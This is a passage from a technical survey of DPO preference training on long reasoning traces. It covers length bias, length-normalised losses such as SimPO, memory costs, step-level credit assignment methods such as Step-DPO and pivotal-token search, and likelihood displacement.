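| 4 | 93.7% / 5.0% | 86.7% / 2.3% |

With a lower beta, the loss kept changing the model for longer and ruined it. The learning rate of 0.0001 was high for DPO, and nothing in the DPO runs kept the model close to good text, so gentler training might have avoided this.

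Measurements on responses of 8,000 tokens or more are scarce. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which describes a system that writes long illustrated reports, has the closest. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 pairs with an average sequence length of 6,946 tokens and beta at 0.1. After one pass through the data, or about 125 updates, the loss was 0.024 and the implicit rewards ranked nearly every pair correctly. A pair with that loss has a reward margin of 3.7. Dividing by beta and the average length gives a difference in log-probability ratio of about 0.005 per token.

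The loss probably also fell so fast because the chosen and rejected responses were easy to tell apart by style. The chosen ones came from a human-curated collection and the rejected ones from the model itself. The model ranked the pairs almost perfectly but still was not good at the task, and the paper has an appendix on DPO's underperformance.

*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), one of the few papers on preference training for large reasoning models, treats the sampled reasoning as a source of noise in the gradient. Its method samples a second set of responses with the reasoning left empty.

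### When the wrong answer is longer

The two responses in a pair rarely have the same length, and in reasoning data the wrong one is usually longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) measured this on 150 maths problems, with ten answers per problem from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. These comparisons are within each problem, so the difference cannot simply be due to hard problems having longer answers.

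A long response may be wrong because the model reached the length limit before giving an answer. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer for nearly all the models it tested, even well below the limit. Loops are another cause. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found more repeated phrases in longer traces, and manual inspection showed that many of these traces were stuck in a loop.

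How accuracy varies with answer length depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to the MATH-500 benchmark into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best groups, which were of medium length, but 44.4% in the longest group. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy was about the same at every length.

A crude example shows how DPO can exploit such a gap. Suppose the chosen response has 4,000 tokens and the rejected one 9,500. At every position, the model learns to give the end-of-response token an extra 0.2 percentage points of probability, taken proportionally from all other tokens. The log-probability of every other token then falls by about 0.002. That adds up to −8 for the chosen response and −19 for the rejected one, so with beta at 0.1 the margin is 1.1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.287, even though the model has learned nothing about mathematics.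 It would now stop after about 500 tokens on average, too early to finish a 4,000-token solution.

Real training can also lower the loss in better ways, but this one is available on every pair whose wrong answer is longer. A developer who wants shorter reasoning may welcome some shortening, but with online DPO, response length can collapse.

In chat data the bias is usually in the opposite direction, because annotators tend to prefer longer answers and reward models tend to give them higher scores. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the resulting verbosity to the loss itself. They show that its derivative with respect to a response's probability is larger when that probability is smaller, as it is for long responses. This part of their argument is weak, because training changes the model's parameters, and the gradient of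 a probability with respect to those parameters contains the probability as a factor, which cancels the effect. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities get equal weights, as in the gradient formula for DPO. The remaining effect of length is that a longer response contributes more terms to the sum.

The bias can build up over several rounds of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model to label new pairs. The winning responses were an average of 1,031 characters longer, and the next round would have reinforced that difference.

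### Lowering beta or dividing by length

The simplest remedy for the collapsing weight is a smaller beta. With beta at 0.002, a 10,000-token pair has the same margin as a 200-token pair at 0.1. But the gradient is also multiplied by beta, so the updates from 200-token pairs in the same dataset are only one-fiftieth as strong as at 0.1.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat data with plain gradient descent and found a "dead zone" at very small values of beta, where the model barely moved. The model's divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 but only 0.54 at 0.01. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, partly hide this effect. A smaller beta also doesn't correct for unequal response lengths, because it shrinks the whole margin by the same factor.

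Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In the stopping example, both averages are −0.002 and the margin is zero, so the uniform shift does not lower the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used this loss because a model could otherwise have learned 447 of the paper's 647 pairs from length alone.

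Beta has a different meaning here because it multiplies log-ratios averaged over tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a setting for the OLMo 2 models with a beta of 5. For two 10,000-token responses, that is equivalent to a beta of 0.0005 in ordinary DPO. To reach a margin of 3, the log-ratios would have to differ by 0.6 per token, compared with 0.003 in ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1. Because a token's log-probability cannot rise above zero, much of this difference may have to come from lowering the probability of the rejected response, which can go badly, as the QwQ results show.

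Normalisation can also hurt for this reason. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding it to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that adding normalisation effectively lowers beta, so the result may be weak evidence of how normalisation performs with a well-chosen beta.

Another side effect is that each token counts for less in a longer response. If the chosen response has 4,000 tokens and the rejected one has 9,500, each chosen token gets about 2.4 times the weight of each rejected token. A mistake in a long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker correction than the same mistake in a short one.

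Switching from DPO to GRPO does not remove the need to deal with length. The original GRPO has the same bias, because it averages the loss over the tokens of each response. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.125 gets a penalty of 0.000125 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant introduced by Zichen Liu and others in 2025, as a correction for these diluted penalties. Another variant, DAPO, gives all tokens in a group the same weight. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that this gives longer responses more influence, and that DAPO also gradually lowers the reward of responses that exceed a length limit.

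### SimPO's average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also divide by length, but they drop the reference model and add a fixed target γ for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

They recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Dividing by length is essential here. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last column gives the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability for one of these versions, where 1 would mean that longer responses always have higher averages.

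| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 0.34 |
| SimPO without dividing by length | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0.82 |

Without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. DPO falls in between because it measures changes from the reference model, so a long response does not start with a lower implicit reward just because it has more tokens.

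These results come from chat, and SimPO may work less well for reasoning. It did much worse than DPO in the LeetCode comparison described earlier. In the chat experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, it made responses shorter overall, but the length bias remained. Looping traces could also cause problems, because repeated text is easy to predict and so has a high average log-probability. If the rejected response loops, SimPO would start with a strongly negative margin on that pair, and much of the training would go toward suppressing the loop.

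### Penalties, partial weights and truncation

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced an explicit length penalty, which adds a term to DPO's margin m:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{penalty}}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\big)$$

The extra term lowers the gradient weight when the chosen response is longer, so the model learns less from that pair, and raises the weight when the rejected response is longer. This makes sense for chat, where the aim is to counter verbosity. Reasoning pairs already push the model towards short answers, and the term strengthens that push.

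α also needs to change. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 for this method in their chat experiments. At that value, if the rejected response were 5,500 tokens longer than the chosen one, the extra term would be −275, and the weight would stay close to 1 until the margin approached 275. If the chosen response were 5,500 tokens longer, the weight would be practically zero from the start.

The developers of the Ling models tried a length penalty and dropped it. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), they report that ordinary DPO did better, particularly on maths and coding. They suspect that the penalty weakened training on difficult cases that need long responses.

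Liu and colleagues instead give less weight to the tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. If ℓ is that length and p_t is the probability of token t, they replace the log-probability of a response with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le \ell}\log p_t+\alpha\sum_{t>\ell}\log p_t,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 ignores the extra tokens. In chat experiments with Llama and Qwen models, setting α below 1 produced responses 10–40% shorter than DPO's and improved benchmark scores. In a reasoning trace, however, the extra tokens include the final answer. When a correct solution is the longer one, a low α removes most of the training on its conclusion.

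*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) avoids this by sampling the same number of tokens from each response. If the responses have 4,000 and 9,500 tokens, it would compute the margin from all 4,000 tokens of the shorter one and 4,000 sampled from anywhere in the longer one.

The next table shows these losses for the two examples above. The middle column is for two 10,000-token responses whose log-ratios differ by 0.01 per token. The last column is for the model that learned only to stop early.

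| Loss | Gradient weight | Margin from stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.022 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Half weight on extra tokens, β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.55 |
| Equal token samples, β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Only length-normalised DPO deals with both problems. A developer could also combine equal token samples with a smaller beta.

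Truncation is the crudest remedy. Training programs commonly cut off the end of sequences that exceed a limit, which removes the final answer from a reasoning trace, so the verifier's label refers to text that is no longer there. The OLMo 2 experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* instead discarded every pair in which either sequence reached 2,048 tokens. That limit would exclude most long reasoning, and a higher limit would still mainly remove hard problems and long wrong answers.

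Truncating a response during generation causes a different error. A verifier finds no answer and marks the response wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. It then becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the model learns to avoid long reasoning.

### Fitting two long responses in memory

A DPO update needs memory for two responses at once. At each position the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) notes that these scores can take up most of the memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4 bytes per score, the scores take about 5 gigabytes for a 10,000-token response and about 10 for a pair. The model's parameters and internal values need additional memory.

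In the *Deep-Reporter* training, DPO used a peak of 73.2 GiB of memory on each of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, compared with 31.5 GiB for supervised fine-tuning. DPO needed more memory partly because it processes responses in pairs and partly because its sequences were nearly twice as long.

Developers have several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Compute the reference log-probabilities once.** The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, used this saving, mentioned earlier, for their 70-billion-parameter version. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that this fixes the reference model for the whole run. It also suits offline training best, since a program cannot score responses that do not exist yet.
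- **Train only an adapter.** An adapter is a small set of added parameters. Switching it off gives back the original model, which can serve as the reference.
- **Process the two responses separately.** *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that this and stored reference values together saved memory and left the training loss nearly identical. *TeleBoost* (2026), which is about video models, applies the idea to the gradient as well. Both halves of DPO's gradient share one weight, so a program can find the weight first and then process one response at a time.
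- **Split each response across GPUs.** The program must add up the log-probabilities from all GPUs before it computes the loss, as *360-LLaMA-Factory* (2025) explains. Adding up separate losses would give the wrong result, because the loss is not a linear function of the log-probabilities.
- **Skip part of the computation.** *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* describes training on randomly selected parts of each pair. This made training 1.4 times as fast and lowered peak memory, with slightly lower average accuracy.

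SimPO needs no reference model. Meng and colleagues found that it used about 10% less memory and ran in about 20% less time than a standard version of DPO, but storing DPO's reference values removes most of that advantage.

### What to watch during a run

A falling loss is a poor guide on long responses. It can approach zero because the margin adds up over thousands of tokens, and Kruzhilov found that runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in how far the model had moved. A developer can learn more from these measurements:

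- **The margin, in total and per token.** A large total with a tiny difference per token means that the pairs have stopped contributing before the model has changed much. The pass rate on held-out problems shows whether it has improved.
- **Ranking accuracy, split by which response is longer.** If the implicit rewards rank pairs correctly when the wrong answer is longer but not when the right one is, the model has probably learned length.
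- **The length of new responses, with right and wrong ones counted separately.** A drop in both, without a higher pass rate, suggests that the model is cutting its reasoning short.
- **The share of truncated responses, both in the training pairs and in new samples.** If many rejected responses are unfinished, a higher length limit or a filter should come before any change to the loss.

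## Finding the error inside a long chain of thought

Suppose a model works through a maths problem in ten steps of 100 tokens each. The first six steps are correct, but the model drops a minus sign in the seventh and uses the wrong value in the last three. A verifier marks the answer wrong, so the solution becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. DPO pushes down the log-probability of all 1,000 tokens with the same weight, although 600 of them belong to correct steps. Working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure is called credit assignment.

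Chosen responses have the same problem in reverse. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, examines a GPT-4o solution to a MATH benchmark problem. The researchers had the model finish the solution 529 times from each token and recorded how often it got the right answer. The success rate started at 31%. One lucky token made success likely, and a later one put it at risk again. If this solution were a chosen response, DPO would also raise the probability of the harmful token.

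### Which tokens cancel

If the chosen response begins with the same six steps as the rejected one, word for word, the first 600 tokens have the same log-probabilities in both responses, so they cancel in the margin and in the gradient. DPO then pushes down only steps seven through ten of the rejected response, and pushes up whatever the chosen response has in their place.

The cancellation stops at the first token that differs. If one solution begins "Let n be" and the other "Suppose n is", every later token follows different text, so even an identical fourth step has a different log-probability in each. The updates for that step may still partly cancel, because the network responds similarly to similar contexts, but this isn't guaranteed. Separately sampled responses usually diverge early. If two samples agree on each next token 95% of the time, they share about 19 tokens on average before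 diverging.

Averaging over many pairs brings further cancellation. Let v(s) be the chance that the model reaches a right answer after writing the text s, and v(s,a) the chance once it has added the token a. P(s,a) is the probability that a response begins with s followed by a, and p is the pass rate. This beginning occurs in correct responses with frequency P(s,a)v(s,a)/p and in wrong ones with frequency P(s,a)(1−v(s,a))/(1−p). The difference is the average push on the token:

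$$P(s,a)\,\frac{v(s,a)-p}{p(1-p)}$$

The gradients of the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens average to zero, so replacing p in the numerator with v(s) doesn't change the total update. The effective push on a token is therefore proportional to v(s,a) − v(s), the amount by which the token changes the chance of success. This holds for DPO's first update on pairs of right and wrong answers sampled from the starting model.

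So the labels do contain the right information on average. If the model solves half of all its attempts but 60% of those that begin with the six correct steps, these steps appear in chosen responses 1.5 times as often as in rejected ones. But this signal is noisy. Suppose one decision in a response of T tokens matters, and each of the other tokens makes a random contribution of the same size. Over N responses containing that decision, its contributions add up to N and the random ones to about √(NT). The two are equal when N = T, which means about 1,000 responses for the ten-step solution and 10,000 for a trace of 10,000 tokens. A dataset with one pair per prompt can approach these numbers only if similar decisions recur across problems.

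### Reading DPO as a token-level method

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can learn credit assignment from labels on whole responses. They treat each token as a separate action that may earn its own reward r. For the ideal model, the implicit reward of one token is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

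Here V is the value of a partial response, a measure of how much reward can still follow. Adding these terms over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the value of the prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, so that value also cancels, as Z(x) did in the original derivation. The result is the ordinary DPO loss.

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0 at the end, the value of an unfinished response is

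$$V(s)=\beta\log\big(v(s)\,e^{1/\beta}+1-v(s)\big)$$

where v(s) is now the reference model's chance of success. The table applies this to the rejected ten-step solution with β at 0.1. The chance of success is 50% at the start and 60% after six steps. In one case no continuation can repair the seventh step, and in the other the reference model repairs it one time in a hundred.

| Ideal implicit reward | Error cannot be repaired | Repaired 1% of the time |
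|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–6 together | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Step 7 | −0.95 | −0.41 |
| Steps 8–10 together | 0 | −0.54 |
| Whole response | −0.93 | −0.93 |

The ideal model would therefore give the six correct steps almost the same probability as before. If the mistake can still be fixed, it would also make the last three steps less likely, because they don't fix it.

This reading depends on several conditions. Both responses must begin with the same prompt and run to their end, which excludes truncated responses. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the summed token rewards, whereas a verifier's labels are deterministic. The training data must also be rich enough, because they determine how close the learned token values come to the true ones, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge.

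The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the loss depends only on the total. A model that gave each of the ten steps an implicit reward of −0.093 would have the same loss on this pair as the ideal model. Only other responses that share some of these steps and end differently can distinguish the two models. The proof shows that DPO can represent the right token values, but not that training on a limited set of pairs finds them.

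The evidence in *From r to Q\** is mostly qualitative. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. In another test, a search that kept five candidate texts and extended the most probable ones raised the win rate by 10–15%, but wider searches produced very long summaries and did worse. Planted factual errors in short summaries are much easier to isolate than a subtle error thousands of tokens into a proof.

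Later researchers have tried to make the token values more explicit. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* trains a separate scoring model and warns that using one model's probabilities both to write text and to score it can assign credit wrongly. *TokenRatio* applies the Bradley-Terry assumption to each next token but still learns from ordinary pairs of whole responses.

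### Step-DPO: replacing the first wrong step

A more direct remedy is to build pairs that differ only where the mistake occurs. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, do this in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the developer keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step.
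3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The developer keeps a continuation that reaches the right answer and uses its first step as the chosen step.

The loss is ordinary DPO, with the problem and the correct steps as the prompt. In the ten-step example, the model would train on two versions of step 7. The pair provides no training signal for the first six steps or the last three.

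Lai and colleagues made 10,000 pairs from about 75,000 problems left over from supervised fine-tuning, plus some from another dataset. They used 5,000 of the pairs to compare the method with DPO on whole answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

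With all 10,000 pairs, the larger model reached 64.7% and the smaller one stayed at 55.8%. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, and the lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters could be chance. Step-DPO also had extra information, because GPT-4 or a person had pointed out each error. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of better labels and shorter pairs.

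The source of the replacement step also affected the result. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the smaller model reached only 55.1%, perhaps because it was unlikely to write steps like these itself.

These results date from a period when models wrote short solutions. After Step-DPO, Qwen2-72B-Instruct solved 4 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one fewer than before. Later methods relied less on an outside checker or used more of each solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) scores every step with a reward model trained without human labels. *Step-Controlled DPO* generates rejected solutions whose errors begin at a step the developer chooses, so nobody has to search for the error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also describes step-wise DPO on long chains of thought, in which a language model judges the steps.

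*GPO* (2025) trains from critical steps and gives a theoretical reason for comparing continuations that share a beginning. In its analysis, the reference model writes two continuations of the same partial solution, and the label depends on which one improves the prospects more. Under its assumptions, per-step DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. In its experiments, the DPO version of GPO beat plain DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 percentage points.

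### Pivotal-token search for Phi-4

The Phi-4 team narrowed the pairs down to single tokens. Their pivotal-token search needs a verifier and a model to sample from, but no judge that can recognise a wrong step:

1. Take a response, and estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of text by sampling completions and checking their answers.
2. If the chance changes by less than a set threshold, drop the stretch. Otherwise split it in two and repeat for each part.
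3. When a stretch is down to one token, keep it as pivotal.
4. Form a pair from two possible next tokens at that point, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. All the text before them becomes the prompt.

The search can miss a rise and a fall that cancel within one stretch. The team used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions.

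Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one example, the model can validly multiply out the denominators separately or cross-multiply, but it reaches the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying. The search therefore finds choices that suit this particular model, and a judge looking for false statements would miss them.

The first round of Phi-4's preference training used about 250,000 pairs, most of them multiple-choice questions, maths and code. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole responses, which GPT-4o had judged. These are the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

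| Training | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.1% | 47.3% |
| Pivotal-token pairs | 80.5% | 53.6% |
| Whole-response pairs | 77.6% | 52.4% |
| Both rounds | 80.4% | 56.1% |

On MATH, nearly all the improvement came from the pivotal-token pairs. But the two rounds used different prompts and different judges, so the source of the labels may explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would train on whole responses to the same questions and use the same verifier to choose the winners.

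The search takes a lot of compute for long responses. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one pivotal token, and the developer samples 100 completions at each point tested. The measured change in success rate between two points then has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Finding the token takes about 10 splits, and completions average 500 tokens, so the search generates about 500,000 tokens. A 10,000-token trace needs about 14 splits and completions ten times as long, or about 7 million tokens for a single pair. Training on the resulting one-token pairs takes little compute and avoids the problem of margins that grow with length.

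### HiPO: separate weights for parts of a response

*HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) divides responses without looking for errors. GPT-4.1 rewrites both responses in each pair as three segments: a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the final answer. The loss is a weighted sum of four DPO losses, one for each segment and one for the whole response. A developer can put more weight on the reasoning, but every segment of the chosen response still counts as better than its counterpart. In the ten-step example, all the reasoning would fall into one segment, and DPO would still push down the probability of its correct steps.

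The pairs came from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Preparing the data requires GPT-4.1 to rewrite every pair. The table shows accuracy before training, after ordinary DPO, and after a three-stage run of HiPO that ended with most of the weight on the restatement and the reasoning.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: before / DPO / HiPO | Llama 3.1 8B: before / DPO / HiPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 77.8 / 90.1% | 81.8 / 81.3 / 85.5% |
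| MATH-500 | 60.1 / 60.9 / 66.5% | 47.1 / 48.3 / 47.3% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 58.6 / 57.5 / 61.1% | 46.0 / 44.7 / 46.4% |
| Minerva | 48.3 / 48.8 / 47.7% | 42.6 / 39.5 / 38.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 / 0.7 / 3.3% | 7.3 / 5.7 / 0.7% |

The gain of almost 14 percentage points on GSM8K is large, but the Llama model improved much less, and both models got worse on Minerva and AIME, the two tests with the lowest scores. HiPO also learned from GPT-4.1's rewritten text, while the DPO baseline used the original answers, so the better text could account for much of the gain. Training with ordinary DPO on the rewritten responses would separate the effect of the text from that of the method. Kachroo and colleagues limited sequences to 512 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

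### When a model repairs its own mistakes

Step-DPO assumes that the first wrong step causes the wrong answer, but reasoning models often correct their mistakes in later steps. Suppose the ten-step solution also has an arithmetic slip in step 3, which step 5 corrects. Step-DPO would use step 3 as the rejected step, although step 7 caused the wrong answer. Training against the slip may still help somewhat, but it doesn't train the model to avoid the error in step 7.

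The chosen step can also be wrong, because a continuation that reaches the right answer may begin with a bad step and correct it later. Lai and colleagues recommend filtering out such cases.

Researchers also disagree about how to label the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels partial solutions instead of single steps and counts every one that contains an error as wrong, however it continues, so the repair in step 5 gets no credit. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a later step as wrong if it builds on the mistake, but as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

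Yang and colleagues tested existing step-level reward models, which score each step of a solution, on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model that wrote the solutions had made mistakes and fixed them. The table shows how often each reward model accepted the solutions as correct.

| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistakes, then repairs |
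|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A developer who used the weakest of these to choose pairs would often penalise self-correction.

Sampled completions can be used to search for an error without first defining what counts as one. If the model nearly always repairs the slip in step 3, its chance of success hardly falls there, and the search moves on to step 7. The drop in the chance of success is the right measure for a developer who cares only about the final answer, as the average push v(s,a) − v(s) shows. But it misses bad steps that the model reliably repairs, so it is wrong for a developer who wants every step to be sound.

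Such estimates take a lot of compute and are noisy. Yang and colleagues labelled almost a million steps with eight completions each, which took about 23,040 GPU hours, or 83 seconds per step. When two different models completed the same partial solutions, their labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and on fewer in longer solutions. Yang and colleagues instead had a reasoning model judge each step by their two rules. On the same solutions, the resulting reward model picked a correct answer from 64 attempts in 78.6% of cases, compared with 76.0% for one trained on labels from completions.

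The first error in a long trace can be hard to locate. *InT* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model look for the origin of its own failure, and notes that a misread problem or unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps before it causes visible trouble. Models also do not reliably recover from early mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy was 40% lower when a model's first reasoning step was wrong.

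Step-DPO can be adapted to long traces. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on steps from solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. Each round used about 3,000 prompts, with four steps per prompt and two candidates for each step. To judge which candidate was more likely to lead to a right answer, they sampled eight completions from each, often with a smaller and faster model, for a total of about 192,000 completions per round. Each new round used fresh candidates from the updated model.

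Eight completions give a rough estimate of a success rate. Xiong and colleagues keep a pair if the logarithms of its two success rates differby more than 0.4. A pair with three successes out of eight for one step and two out of eight for the other would pass, although chance easily produces such a difference. They report higher accuracy than distillation, reinforcement learning and other preference methods with the same amount of data, but their system also has a separate planning component that writes a short goal before each step, so the result does not isolate the effect of step-level pairs.

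### Does reinforcement learning solve the problem?

GRPO has the same limitation as DPO's coarse labels, because all the tokens in a response share one advantage, although advocates of reinforcement learning often present it as the solution to those labels. *CAPO* (2025) illustrates the problem with two wrong answers that a right-or-wrong reward penalises equally. One follows sound reasoning until an off-by-one error at the end, and the other uses an irrelevant strategy from the start.

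GRPO instead relies on averaging over many samples from the current model. On average, its plain advantage pushes each token in proportion to v(s,a) − v(s), as right-wrong pairs do at the first update. In practice, GRPO differs from offline DPO because it keeps drawing fresh samples as the model changes, so it keeps estimating which choices help the current model. Online DPO does this too, so the benefit is not specific to reinforcement learning.

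PPO can do more than GRPO because it trains a value model, which GRPO dropped. The value model predicts the final reward from any point in a response. PPO can score a step by how much the prediction changes, or by how far the final reward differs from the prediction made before the step. In practice, a setting called λ blends the two. The table applies both methods to the original ten-step solution. It assumes that the value model is exact, that the model being trained cannot repair the error, and that half the answers in the GRPO group are correct.

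| Method | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, plain advantage | −0.5 each | −0.5 | −0.5 each |
| PPO, change in prediction | +0.1 in total | −0.6 | 0 |
| PPO, final reward minus prediction | −0.5 to −0.6 each | −0.6 | 0 |

Only the change in prediction singles out step 7. The other setting does not penalise the steps after the error, but it still penalises the correct ones before it. A real value model also makes prediction errors, which move the blame to the wrong step. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) makes the predictions for whole reasoning steps instead of tokens, so all the tokens in a step receive a consistent signal.

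Step-level reward models also supply information that a single score per response lacks. Developers can train them on human labels, a language model's judgements or sampled completions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd as an example of the last approach, which labels a step by how often completions from it reach the right answer. Developers can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning or to build pairs for a preference method, as Full-Step-DPO does. In either case, the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues cite this risk and the need for repeated retraining as reasons to avoid a separate step-level reward model.

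## Keeping correct answers from losing probability

DPO can make a right answer less likely even as the loss falls, because the loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the right and wrong answers. Suppose a right solution and a wrong one, each 1,000 tokens long, both have a log-probability of −300 under the reference model. After some training, the right one has fallen to −320, which makes it about 500 million times less likely, and the wrong one has fallen to −350. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −2 and −5, so the margin has grown from 0 to 3 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049.

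Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this loss of probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain what the chosen response loses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement can occur even with short responses and small datasets. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

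| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

A correct answer can lose probability because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and gives high scores to tokens whose own vectors point the same way. Suppose these vectors had only one dimension, agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. To favour No over Never, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No minus Never, which is +1. This raises the score of Yes and lowers the score of No, while the score of Never falls twice as fast. A move of 1.5 could take Yes from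 10% to 70%, No from 85% to 30% and Never from 5% to 0.4%. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the effect is usually less extreme, but Razin and colleagues prove that other tokens still gain or lose according to how their vectors align with that difference.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Pushing down one token's probability moves most of the freed probability to whichever other token was already the most likely. The less likely the rejected token, the stronger the effect. In the next table, each update pushes down one of four possible next tokens with the same strength.

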